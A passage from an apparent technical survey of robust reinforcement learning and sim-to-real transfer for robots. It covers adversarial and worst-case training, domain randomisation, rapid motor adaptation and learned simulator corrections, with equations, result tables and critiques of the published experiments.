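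Training against an adversary replaces the set of simulators with a second learner. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, an adversary $\nu$ pushes on the robot with limited forces $b_t$ while the policy acts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\right]$$

The two networks take turns learning, and the limit on the forces corresponds to the randomisation range. Kim and Sreenath note that this kind of training is often unstable and tends to protect the policy only against disturbances similar to those the adversary has found.

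### The curve between nominal and worst-case performance

A designer need not choose between the nominal model and the worst case before seeing what each choice costs. In 2006, Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to compute the whole curve of best trade-offs. Let $P(\pi)$ be a policy's return under the nominal parameters and $R(\pi)$ its worst return over the set. They maximise

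$$\lambda P(\pi) + (1-\lambda) R(\pi)$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0, which counts only the worst case, to 1, which counts only the nominal model. A policy lies on the curve if no other policy with the same worst-case return has a higher nominal return. They prove that every policy on the curve maximises this sum for some $\lambda$, so sweeping $\lambda$ finds them all.

The sweep is efficient when only the rewards are uncertain. If a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, its nominal return is the sum of the rewards weighted by these frequencies. Its worst-case return is a minimum over possible rewards, which linear programming duality turns into a maximum over a few extra variables. The result is a single linear program in which $\lambda$ appears only in the objective, so the region of allowed solutions has the same corners for every $\lambda$, and one of those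 corners is always optimal. The algorithm finds the best corner for $\lambda=0$ and steps to neighbouring corners as $\lambda$ rises. The number of steps could in theory grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but the method works well in practice.

In one example, a machine wears out in stages. At each stage the operator either replaces it at a known cost or keeps running it at a cost that becomes higher and less certain with wear. The best policy for the nominal costs has a total cost of 16.79, which rises to 29.28 in the worst case. The best worst-case policy has a total cost of 18.76 nominally and 25.68 in the worst case. Choosing the second policy over the first therefore raises the nominal cost by 12 per cent and lowers the worst-case cost by 12 per cent.

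Uncertain dynamics are harder to handle than uncertain rewards. As Grand-Clément points out, the return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, because a changed probability affects every later step. A robot that stays upright with probability 0.98 at each step lasts 50 steps on average, and one with probability 0.99 lasts 100.

The other reason is that the best compromise may depend on the past. Xu and Mannor prove this with a small example, adapted here to a robot in a building. The robot starts in the left or right corridor with equal probability. The right corridor always leads to a junction. The left corridor leads to an exit worth 10 under the nominal model, but to the same junction in the worst case. At the junction, one door is worth 5 for certain, and the other is worth 8 nominally and 4 at worst.

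With equal weight on the two criteria, a robot from the right should take the risky door, because $8+4$ is more than $5+5$. A robot from the left should take the safe door, because it would never have reached the junction under the nominal model. Only the worst case counts for that robot, and 5 is more than 4. A policy that sees only the robot's current position cannot make both choices, so it must also use the robot's history. The number of possible histories grows very quickly with time, which makes the general problem intractable.

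### Policies that tie in the worst case

A worst-case objective ranks two policies equally if they do equally badly under the worst conditions, even if one does much better under other conditions. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with two states, only one of which gives a reward. From the other state, one action reaches the rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and a second with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is unknown and lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0, neither action ever reaches the rewarding state, and every policy has a return of 0, so the worst-case objective doesn't favour either action. But at $\xi=0.5$, with a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the first action gives a return of 4.5 and always taking the second gives 6.2.

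They call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every possible set of probabilities and strictly better under at least one. They prove that, for rectangular sets, some policy is always both best-effort and optimal in the worst case. Their algorithm finds all the policies with the highest worst-case return, then keeps those with the highest best-case return. If several remain, it compares how fast their returns rise as conditions begin to improve from the worst case, and then how fast they fall as conditions begin to worsen from the best. The extra steps don't lower the worst-case return, because they only choose among policies that tie on it.

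Abate and colleagues tested the method with a robot on a slippery grid. Every move came in two versions, one with a fixed probability of slipping and one with a probability that might be lower but was never higher. The two versions were equally good in the worst case. PRISM, a widely used program for solving such problems, tended to choose whichever version came first in the file. When the better version came second, PRISM chose it in only 21 to 23 per cent of states. The new method chose it in every state. On a grid of 10,000 states, it raised the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds.

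The method breaks ties only between policies with exactly the same worst case. Training a neural network on a complicated robot will rarely produce such ties, and Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work.

### RAPO and the balance it claims

Kim and Sreenath aim for an objective between the average and the worst case. Their method, robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO), adds two kinds of pessimism to PPO. One acts on the choice of simulator. RAPO keeps a collection of simulators with different parameters and scores each one by how well the current policy expects to do after a single step in it. Simulator $k$, with score $h_k$ and original weight $\rho_k$, then gets a new weight

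$$w_k \propto \rho_k\, e^{-\beta h_k}$$

so low-scoring simulators count for more. A limit on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new weights have moved from the old ones, sets $\beta$. If the scores were the returns of the fast policy in the table of ten simulators, $\beta=0.2$ would raise the weight of its one bad simulator from 10 to 45 per cent.

The other kind of pessimism acts on each prediction of what happens next. PPO's value estimates normally use the average value of the possible next states. RAPO instead uses

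$$-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-\eta V(s'_i)}\right)-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}$$

where $V(s'_i)$ is the estimated value of the $i$-th of $m$ sampled next states, and $\epsilon$ is another limit on KL divergence. This is essentially the entropic risk that Fujinami and colleagues use as a dial between the average and the worst case, with the sign reversed because returns are good and costs are bad. A larger $\eta$ puts more emphasis on the worst next states. The right $\eta$ differs from one situation to another, so a small network called AdvNet learns to predict it, although in the published algorithm a short numerical search still corrects each prediction.

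The main experiments used four simulated walking and running robots: Walker2d, Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Kim and Sreenath scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value in steps of 0.1. The training range was 0.8 to 1.2. On Walker2d, they trained each method with five random seeds and used the same number of simulated steps and the same network sizes for all methods.

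Inside the training range, RAPO's returns stayed close to those of plain PPO and occasionally exceeded them, even at nominal settings. Outside that range, PPO's returns collapsed, while RAPO's declined only modestly. Adding ordinary randomisation to PPO slowed the decline but did not prevent it. RARL was unstable, and EPOpt was conservative. The methods differed less on Ant. Hopper was the most sensitive to changes, and PPO and RARL deteriorated quickly on it. Increasing friction above its nominal value made no difference on any of the four robots.

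Removing either kind of pessimism made RAPO less robust, and removing both, which leaves PPO with ordinary randomisation, led to the steepest decline.

All five methods also have results on a harder task, in which a simulated 280-gram quadrotor has to move a load, hung from a flexible cable, along a looping path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to half a metre long. In the test outside that range, the load weighed 0.5 kilograms, nearly twice as much as the quadrotor, the cable was a metre long, and the random disturbances could be twice as strong as in training.

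| Method | Crashes outside the range | Error inside the range (cm) | Error outside the range (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| PPO with randomisation | 12% | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| RARL | 25% | 8.4 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 40% | 7.5 | 18.2 |

Within the range, RAPO raised the error by about 1 per cent compared with plain PPO, randomisation by 4 per cent, RARL by 12 per cent and EPOpt by 21 per cent. The errors include only the flights that did not crash, so the comparison outside the range probably makes the other methods look better than they are. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report 20 flights, which can only give multiples of 5 per cent, so the rates of 12 and 16 per cent must come from some other count. Zero crashes in 20 flights is also compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent.

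The claim of a favourable balance therefore rests on simulated tests in which RAPO matched PPO inside the randomisation range and lost less performance outside it. Both methods trained for the same number of simulated steps, but RAPO needs more computation for each one. Many of its tests used a collection of 16 simulators, which adds about 16 one-step simulations for every step the policy takes. Training with 4 to 32 simulators always finished within 45 minutes, and the benefit of adding more mostly levelled off at 16. PPO might do better with the same computing time as RAPO, or with a wider randomisation range, since much of RAPO's advantage appears at settings outside PPO's training range.

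Kim and Sreenath also derive a limit on how much nominal performance the pessimism about next states can take away. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

With the common discount factor of 0.99, however, no policy can earn more than 100, and the limit on the loss exceeds 100 even when $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The formula shows how the loss shrinks with $\epsilon$, but it is too loose to predict the small losses in the experiments.

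RAPO may keep its nominal performance for a simpler reason. In its published algorithm, the policy gathers experience in the nominal simulator, and the altered simulators only change the estimates of what would follow each action. The TOCABI humanoid trained with random network torques also walked accurately at nominal settings, and half of its simulated robots were likewise left undisturbed during training.

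### Wider ranges in standard benchmarks

The RAPO experiments compared objectives at one training range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* uses only the average-case objective and compares no randomisation with four increasingly wide ranges, on 18 simulated control tasks. The ranges are multiples of the nominal values. The paper tests three algorithms: PPO; SAC, which learns from a store of past experience; and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the robot and plans with it.

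| Level | Mass | Joint damping | Motor strength | Friction | Limb length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.95–1.05 |
| Moderate | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.7 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Broad | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–2.0 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.85–1.15 |
| Extensive | 0.5–1.8 | 0.3–3.0 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.8–1.2 |

The researchers tested every policy in 15 simulators drawn from the narrow ranges and in 15 shifted ones, with parameters outside the narrow ranges but inside the broad ones. Randomisation greatly improved SAC on two walking-robot tasks. On a task in which a finger spins an object, narrow randomisation worked well for all three algorithms, even in the shifted simulators. Near nominal settings, narrow randomisation often beat none at all, but widening the ranges further could undo the gain. The broad and extensive ranges covered all the shifted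 simulators, but training on them did not consistently give better results there than training on narrower ranges. No algorithm consistently handled randomisation better than the others.

For each algorithm and level, the researchers tested only the best of several training runs, so the results don't show whether a wide range makes more runs fail.

Training over a wide range of conditions sometimes barely reduces performance. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, trained controllers for a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and simulated quadrotors. Each controller chose a command and how long to hold it, and was rewarded for waiting longer between updates. A conventional controller took over whenever the next state looked unsafe. When the cart-pole's mass dropped by 30 per cent, the learned controller shortened its average wait by 37 per cent, to 0.201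 seconds, and the conventional controller took over in 14 per cent of steps. Training with mass varied by up to 40 per cent removed this sensitivity "at negligible cost to nominal performance". Even without this training, changing the mass of the most detailed quadrotor by 30 per cent in either direction left its average wait at 0.302 seconds.

Haroon and colleagues don't explain why performance fell so little, but the task is probably the reason. A policy can't do better at balancing a pole by pushing closer to a speed limit, and the conventional controller handles the dangerous moments, so the policy has little reason to be cautious.

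### Caution on purpose

Some tasks require caution. *SPiDR* (2025), short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomisation", is a method by Yarden As and colleagues for robots that must keep some measure of danger, such as the expected number of collisions, below a set limit. It compares what the randomised simulators predict for the same action in the same state, and the more the predictions differ, the more it adds to the estimated danger of that action. Where the predictions agree, the policy can still pursue reward with little added caution. A car on a straight road at moderate speed would incur almost no penalty, because it behaves much the same at any plausible level of grip. When cornering near the limit of grip, some simulated cars would hold the road and others would slide, so the penalty would be large.

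Training for the worst case would also slow the car in that corner, but by lowering the value of the whole episode, which mixes reward and safety. Keeping the penalty in the safety limit lets the designer set the acceptable risk without rewriting the reward. However, the method can only react to disagreement between simulators that the randomisation produces. Hu and colleagues' six-legged robot fell because none of its simulators included enough static friction, and when all the simulators leave out the same effect, their predictions will agree but be wrong.

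## A robot hand and a walking robot that adapt as they run

Giving more weight to the worst simulators changes how a policy hedges, but the policy must still hedge as long as it can't tell which machine it is controlling. In the guessing game and the drifting systems, a short memory of recent responses removed much of the loss from hedging. This is harder on real robots, because training has to find a policy that uses its memory well, and the policy has to learn about the robot early enough to benefit.

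### A hand that turns a block

In an early and very large attempt at OpenAI, described in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block on its palm to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row.

The simulator drew the masses of the block and the hand's parts between 0.5 and 1.5 times their estimated values, friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times, and joint damping between 0.3 and 3 times. These values stayed fixed for each episode, so a policy with memory could learn them from the first few seconds of handling. The policy was therefore an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. The comparison policies either had no memory or had memory but trained with less randomisation.

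| Policy | Median rotations on the real hand | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, all randomisations | 13 | 18.8 |
| Memory, no randomised physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| Memory, no randomisation at all | 0 | 1.1 |
| No memory, all randomisations | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Each row comes from ten trials. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the policies with and without memory at different times, on a hand that often broke and changed a little with each repair. This weakens the comparison substantially. When OpenAI reran the same 2018 policy a year later, after changes to the hand and its setup, its mean fell from 18.8 to 4.0, about the same as that of the policy without memory.

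The simulated results are better evidence. The policy with memory did better than the one without when every randomisation was switched on, but with no randomisation the two learned equally fast and ended up equally good. So turning a block doesn't itself require memory, and memory probably helps the policy cope with hidden parameters. Andrychowicz and colleagues also found that after five seconds of handling, the network's internal state could be used to predict with 80 per cent accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average, although they hadn't trained the network to keep that information.

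### A harder problem to learn

Learning to rotate the block without randomisation took about 3 years of simulated experience. Reaching the same performance with full randomisation took about 100 years. On OpenAI's cluster of 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, that meant 50 hours of training instead of an hour and a half.

This problem differs from hedging because more training can remove it. A policy may be slow or clumsy only because training stopped too early. *TAM* (2026), a paper on robot arms, lists both problems: broad randomisation can make behaviour more conservative or harder to optimise. The two are easy to confuse because both lower the score at the end of training.

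One way to make learning easier is to start with a single simulator and add variety as the policy improves. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called automatic domain randomisation. Every parameter starts at its calibrated value, with a range of zero width. From time to time the program sets one parameter to one end of its current range, draws all the others at random, and counts how many targets the policy reaches. Once it has enough results for that end, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, that end of the range moves outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the end moves back in. The engineers still choose the thresholds and the step size, but they no longer choose the final ranges.

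Akkaya and colleagues compared this with training from scratch on fixed ranges of four different widths. The policy with growing ranges reached a high score soonest, and the wider the fixed ranges were, the longer training took. They suspect that if the task were hard enough and the fixed ranges wide enough, a policy trained from scratch would never succeed often enough to learn.

They also compared the method with hand-picked ranges on the block task. All the simulated scores in the table come from tests on the hand-picked ranges.

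| Training | Simulated rotations (maximum 50) | Rotations on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and with more computing | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After 14 days of training, the policy with automatic ranges did slightly worse in simulation than the one with hand-picked ranges, which matched the test conditions exactly. This is what we would expect if it were hedging. But with much more training it did better, even though its ranges were by then at least twice as wide on average, so it was probably behind earlier because it hadn't finished learning. The policy with hand-picked ranges didn't get the same extra training, so it might have improved too.

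For the Rubik's cube, OpenAI trained over several months on 920 machines and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The best policy made an average of 26.8 successful moves in ten trials on the real hand. In two of the trials it solved a fully scrambled cube, which takes 43 moves. A policy trained for two weeks on hand-picked randomisation ranges averaged 1.8 moves.

Training has since come to need much less compute, and both ideas are still used. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) trains a hand in 16,384 parallel simulations on one GPU. The random forces and some sensor faults start small and grow between iterations 2,000 and 12,000 of a 40,000-iteration run. The hand policy in *Dex-One2Many* (2026) still uses an LSTM.

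### Getting faster during a trial

Akkaya and colleagues also measured whether the hand sped up as it handled the cube. In 10,000 simulated trials, they timed successive flips, in which the hand brings a different face to the top. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones settled at about 4 seconds.

To check that memory was responsible, the researchers erased the network's internal state partway through. The next flip took longer, though the increase was much smaller than the extra time on the first flip, and the times then came down again. They explain that the cube starts each trial in a random position, but the hand already had it in a good one when the memory was erased. So only part of the 1.6 seconds comes from the policy learning about the cube, and the rest comes from getting a proper hold of it.

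In another test, they changed the physics but left the memory intact. The flips slowed down again, and the hand failed more often than after its memory was erased, presumably because it was still acting on what it had learned before the change.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

The LSTM had to learn how to move the block and, at the same time, how to work out the hidden parameters from what happened. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) separates these two tasks. Rapid Motor Adaptation trains a controller entirely in simulation for the A1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot from Unitree.

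In the first stage the policy is allowed to cheat. The simulator knows the true conditions $e_t$, a list of 17 numbers: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground. A small network $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers $z_t$, and the policy $\pi$ receives those along with the robot's state $x_t$ and its previous action:

$$z_t = \mu(e_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t)$$

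Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so $z_t$ ends up containing whatever information about the conditions is useful for walking. Training took about 24 hours on a desktop computer with one GPU.

A real robot doesn't know its $e_t$. In the second stage, Kumar and colleagues therefore freeze the policy and train another network $\phi$ to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which is half a second of walking:

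$$\hat z_t = \phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\, a_{t-50:t-1})$$

A joint commanded to move to a certain angle doesn't quite get there, and the size of the error depends on the load, the motors and the ground. The simulator can supply the true $z_t$ at every moment, so the network learns to predict it by ordinary supervised learning, which took three hours. If the training data came only from a robot walking with the true $z_t$, it would contain nothing but good walking. So during training the simulated robot walks with the network's own estimates, which are bad at first.

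On the real robot, the estimating network runs 10 times a second and the policy runs 100 times a second, using the latest estimate. Neither network needs the true values. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single policy that took the whole history as input, but it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation.

They then compared several versions in simulation, with loads, friction and motor strengths slightly beyond the training ranges.

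| Policy | Success | Share of episode upright | Distance (m) | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be robust | 62.4% | 0.80 | 1.13 | 528 |
| Estimates the 17 true numbers | 56.5% | 0.74 | 1.17 | 566 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, estimator off | 52.1% | 0.75 | 1.15 | 524 |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% | 0.85 | 1.34 | 500 |
| Given the true $z_t$ | 76.2% | 0.86 | 1.35 | 485 |

Kumar and colleagues call the robust policy very conservative. The adaptive robot covered 19 per cent more ground than the robust one because it stayed upright about 6 per cent longer and walked about 12 per cent faster while it was up. It also used about 5 per cent less torque. It closed four fifths of the gap in success rate between the robust policy and a policy that was given the true conditions, and nearly all of the gap in distance. But the reward did not increase for speeds above 0.35 metres per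 second, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adaptation would raise a robot's top speed.

Two of the adaptive versions did worse than the robust policy. A policy that relies on information about its conditions performs badly when that information is missing or wrong, and the robust policy never relied on it. Estimating all 17 numbers is also unnecessarily hard, since some combinations affect the robot in the same way and call for the same action.

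On the real A1, Kumar and colleagues compared adaptation with the manufacturer's controller and with their own policy with the estimator switched off, but not with the robust policy. With a load of more than 8 kilograms and no estimator, the robot rarely fell, but it stopped moving forward. With the estimator, it carried 12 kilograms, its own weight. The policy without the estimator had been trained with an estimate it no longer received, so its standing still is weak evidence about whether ordinary randomised training makes a policy too cautious.

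### How large the loss can be in theory

Chen, Hu and colleagues, who showed that a policy with memory loses very little when the simulators are clearly different, also studied harder cases. If two simulators are nearly alike, the policy may never be sure which one it is in. For $M$ simulators and an episode of $H$ steps, Chen and colleagues prove that the best randomised policy's loss on the real machine is then at most of the order of

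$$D\sqrt{M^3 H\log(MH)}$$

where $D$ is the average number of steps needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. The loss grows with the square root of the episode's length, so the loss per step still shrinks towards zero. They also prove that no policy can guarantee a slower rate than the square root in general, and that a policy without memory can lose a fixed amount at every step in the worst case.

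The proof starts with a policy that someone could write by hand, which experiments for a while and then acts on what it has found. Suppose its loss is at most $C$ in every simulator. The best randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$. Its losses across the $M$ simulators therefore add up to at most $MC$, and because no loss is negative, its loss in any one simulator is at most $MC$.

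The result is a guarantee about long episodes. With ten simulators, a $D$ of 10 steps and the proof's unspecified constant set to 1, the limit only drops below the largest possible loss after about 1.7 million steps, which is more than four and a half hours for a robot that acts 100 times a second. The A1 needed half a second of data, so the formula is far too pessimistic to predict what a particular robot will lose.

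The theory assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other. Without this, the loss can grow in proportion to the episode's length. For example, a car that learns how slippery the road is by sliding off it can't use that knowledge if it can't get back on. The theory also assumes that the real machine is among the simulators. When the parameters vary continuously, the limit on the loss is divided by the probability that training draws a simulator close to the real machine. Doubling the ranges of ten independent parameters cuts that probability about a thousandfold, so the theory gives a reason not to widen ranges indefinitely, even when the policy has memory.

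Chen and colleagues also assume that training finds the best policy for the randomised simulators. Their limit therefore leaves out the extra experience needed for learning, which was 97 years at OpenAI.

### When adaptation pays

Adapting to a hidden condition helps only if the condition lasts longer than it takes to identify. In the cornering example with 30 per cent uncertainty about grip, the single safe speed was 0.837 and a car that knew the grip averaged 0.996. If the car needs two corners to measure the grip and the road changes every ten, it averages about 0.96. If the road changes every two corners, it gains nothing. Kumar and colleagues' simulated tests were close to this limit, since conditions changed about once a second on average and the estimator used the previous half second of data. A competing method that needed many trial runs to adjust succeeded in only 41.7 per cent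 of episodes.

The robot's motion also has to reveal the condition. A walking robot touches the ground all the time, but an arm pushing an object touches it only now and then. In *Phys2Real* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), an arm pushed a T-shaped block to a target position on a table. A small metal weight shifted the block's centre of mass towards the top or the bottom. The method estimates the centre of mass from recent pushes, as in Rapid Motor Adaptation, and separately from photographs of the block, using the language model GPT-5. The policy takes as input an average of the two estimates, with more weight on the less uncertain one.

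| Policy | Success, weight at top | Time (s) | Success, weight at bottom | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, no estimate | 24% | 37.0 | 79% | 37.5 |
| Estimate from pushes only | 14% | 37.2 | 79% | 45.2 |
| Estimate from photographs only | 5% | 40.8 | 92% | 38.3 |
| Both estimates | 57% | 39.6 | 100% | 44.3 |
| True centre of mass | 90% | 43.4 | 96% | 37.8 |

With the weight at the top, using either estimate alone was worse than using no estimate. The estimate from photographs was off by about 2 centimetres. The estimate from pushes started near the middle of the training range and took time to correct. Wang and colleagues think the first few pushes had already put the block in positions the policy had not trained for. In one trial they plot, the combined estimate took about 40 seconds to reach the true value, roughly as long as an average trial.

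The randomised policy was at least as fast as the others here, but it performed worse because it missed the target more often. On another task, pushing a hammer, Wang and colleagues report that their policy was faster, averaging 77.8 seconds against 90.7 for the randomised one. Both succeeded in all 15 trials. But the times varied by more than 40 seconds from trial to trial, so a difference of 13 seconds could easily be chance, and the randomised policy placed the hammer slightly more accurately.

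Finally, knowledge of the condition must change what the robot should do. Akkaya and colleagues found that the Rubik's cube policy's memory held good information about the cube's size but little about its mass. Their explanation is that size affects how hard it is to turn a face, while mass hardly does. The policy for the plain block, which tosses the block around, stored more about mass.

Memory can even lower performance when the policy already observes everything it needs. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained racing drones on many tracks, and a version with an LSTM scored 13.4 per cent lower than one without. The score is the success rate divided by the lap time, and it dropped mainly because the LSTM version failed more often, since completed laps took about as long with either version. The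 inputs already showed the next two gates, and Green and colleagues suggest that the drone had all the information it needed. The LSTM version also took longer to train.

That explanation doesn't fit the Delft racing drones, whose thrust and motor strengths were hidden. Ferede and colleagues saw no clear gain from giving the policy a short history, or even the exact parameters, so the likely obstacle was the learning itself. Kumar and colleagues trained a policy of similar size that did learn to use such parameters, but they used 1.2 billion simulated steps instead of 100 million and a separate network to compress the parameters.

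An estimator trained in simulation also gets no training on conditions the simulator left out. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model of the robot's dynamics alongside the policy and adapt that model to the conditions the robot meets. Their two-legged robot walked with a load of 80 per cent of its own weight and on an oiled floor.

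## A racing car and a humanoid trained in corrected simulators

With adaptation, the policy resolves the uncertainty while it runs. Engineers can also remove some of it before training, by recording the real machine and correcting the simulator until it reproduces the recording. Correcting the values of physical parameters, such as mass or tyre grip, is called system identification. Randomisation then has to cover only the remaining error, and with a narrower range the policy has less need to be cautious.

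### A small racing car with a fitted model

Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, did this with a radio-controlled car. The car has a one-eighth-scale chassis and belongs to F1TENTH, a research platform for small autonomous racing cars. An expert drove it for 36 minutes on several tracks, trying to cover its full range of tyre slip, while motion-capture cameras and onboard sensors recorded it 100 times a second.

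The simulator treats each pair of wheels as one wheel and uses a detailed formula for tyre forces. It also includes the lag of the steering motor:

$$\dot\delta = \frac{1}{T_\delta}\left(\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\delta\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the steering angle, $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the commanded angle, and $T_\delta$ is the time the steering takes to cover 63 per cent of a commanded change. Wheel speed follows the same rule with its own time constant.

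To fit the parameters, the team started the model from a recorded state, gave it the recorded commands, and let it run on its own predictions for 85 samples, or 0.85 seconds. They then adjusted the parameters by gradient descent to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded motion. Model errors are easier to detect over a long prediction because they accumulate. If the model's acceleration is wrong by 0.5 metres per second squared, its speed is off by only 0.005 metres per second after one sample, but after 85 samples its position is off by 18 centimetres on a track one metre wide.

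The policy then trained in this simulator for 120 million steps, or about 69 days of driving. It earned a reward for progress along the track's centreline and lost one point for leaving the track. Its inputs included the car's motion and the shape of the track ahead, but it had no memory.

Czechmanowski and colleagues still randomised the fitted model. At the start of each episode, they multiplied parameters by random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0, 2, 5 or 10 per cent. For one set of policies they varied only the friction between tyre and track, which changes with dust and temperature. For the other they varied all the car model's parameters, including mass, inertia and weight distribution. They drove 20 laps with each policy.

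With more friction randomisation, lap times tended to rise but the car strayed less beyond the track's edge, which is the usual trade-off. Randomising everything gave slower laps and more straying than randomising friction alone. Czechmanowski and colleagues attribute the slower laps to the policy's lack of memory.

The remaining tests used the policy trained with 2 per cent variation in friction. A uniform range with the same variance would be plus or minus 3.5 per cent, which lengthens the turn in the hand-solved corner by only about 1.8 per cent. The table compares this policy with three other drivers over 20 laps each. Off-track error is the distance beyond the track edge, added up over time and averaged per lap.

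| Driver | Fastest clean lap (s) | Average lap (s) | Off-track error (m·s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 5.561 | 5.768 ± 0.10 | 0.0022 |
| Learned policy, no motor lag in the simulator | 6.430 | 6.785 ± 0.22 | 0.0012 |
| Model predictive control | 5.639 | 5.804 ± 0.17 | 0.0008 |
| Human expert | 5.847 | 5.939 ± 0.19 | 0.0197 |

Model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a few seconds ahead (here 2.67), used the same fitted model of the car as the simulator. Its average lap was only 0.04 seconds slower than the learned policy's, too small a difference to separate the two given how much their laps varied. The controller also stayed closer to the track. The learned policy beat the human driver more clearly, by 0.17 seconds on average. The driver had finished fifth in the Polish indoor championships and had two hours of practice, but on a floor more slippery than the carpet often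 used in such races.

Leaving the motor lag out of the simulator had a much larger effect than any of these differences. The policy trained that way steered too late on the real car, and its average lap was 18 per cent longer. Czechmanowski and colleagues conclude that randomisation can't fully compensate for an inaccurate model.

Even the fitted simulator had flaws. A policy that commanded wheel speed directly, instead of its rate of change, received about as much reward in simulation as the main policy. On the real car, it overshot the track's edge by more than 20 centimetres and couldn't finish ten laps without crashing.

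### A learned correction for a humanoid

The designers of the car's simulator knew which effects to include and fitted their values. A humanoid robot has more joints and more effects that nobody has modelled. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a neural network to correct the remaining mismatch between the simulator and the real robot, a Unitree G1 that is 1.35 metres tall and has 23 controlled joints.

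The researchers first trained policies in simulation to imitate human movements taken from video, such as kicks, jumps and sports celebrations. This stage already randomised friction (0.2 to 1.1), command delay (20 to 40 milliseconds) and one motor gain (by a few per cent), and the simulator pushed the robot every ten seconds. The policies ran on the real robot but followed the movements poorly.

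The team then recorded the real robot's states and actions and replayed the actions in the simulator. Because the physics differed, the simulated robot drifted away from the recording. A second network, $\pi^\Delta$, learned by reinforcement learning to adjust each action so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had. Its reward was higher the closer the two robots stayed, with a small penalty for large adjustments. Adding the frozen network to the simulator $f^{\mathrm{sim}}$ gives a corrected simulator:

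$$s_{t+1} = f^{\mathrm{sim}}\left(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Finally, they continued training the original policy in the corrected simulator and put it back on the robot without the correction.

The correction network is removed when the policy moves to the real robot, because the hardware already has the error that the network imitates. Suppose the real knee moves only 90 per cent as far as the simulated knee for the same command. In simulation, the network learns to reduce every knee command by 10 per cent, and the policy trained with it learns to ask for about 11 per cent more. The real knee already falls short by 10 per cent, so keeping the correction would apply the reduction twice.

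Gao and colleagues also tried using the correction without more reinforcement learning, by solving at each moment for the action that would cancel the error. This method performed worse than the unchanged policy. It matches the two robots only one step ahead, and it takes the network into situations it has no data for.

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, had already used learned corrections. The team, led by Elia Kaufmann, fitted models of how real flights differed from simulated ones, added them to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift beat human champions in head-to-head races in June 2022, and the team published the results in 2023. In April 2025, one of Delft's drones also beat human champions, at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

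### Tracking errors against the alternatives

Most of the comparisons for the humanoid are between simulators. Gao and colleagues trained in one simulator, IsaacGym, and used two others, IsaacSim and Genesis, in place of the real world. The table gives the average distance, in millimetres, of the body parts from where they should have been. The replay columns show how far a simulated robot drifts from a recording after one second, and the tracking columns show how closely the retrained policy follows a movement.

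| Method | Replay, IsaacSim | Replay, Genesis | Tracking, easy movements, Genesis | Tracking, hard movements, Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.8 | 82.5 | 140 | 175 |
| System identification | 77.6 | 76.5 | 127 | 186 |
| Learned correction to the state | 68.1 | 50.2 | 168 | 190 |
| ASAP | 37.9 | 36.9 | 125 | 129 |

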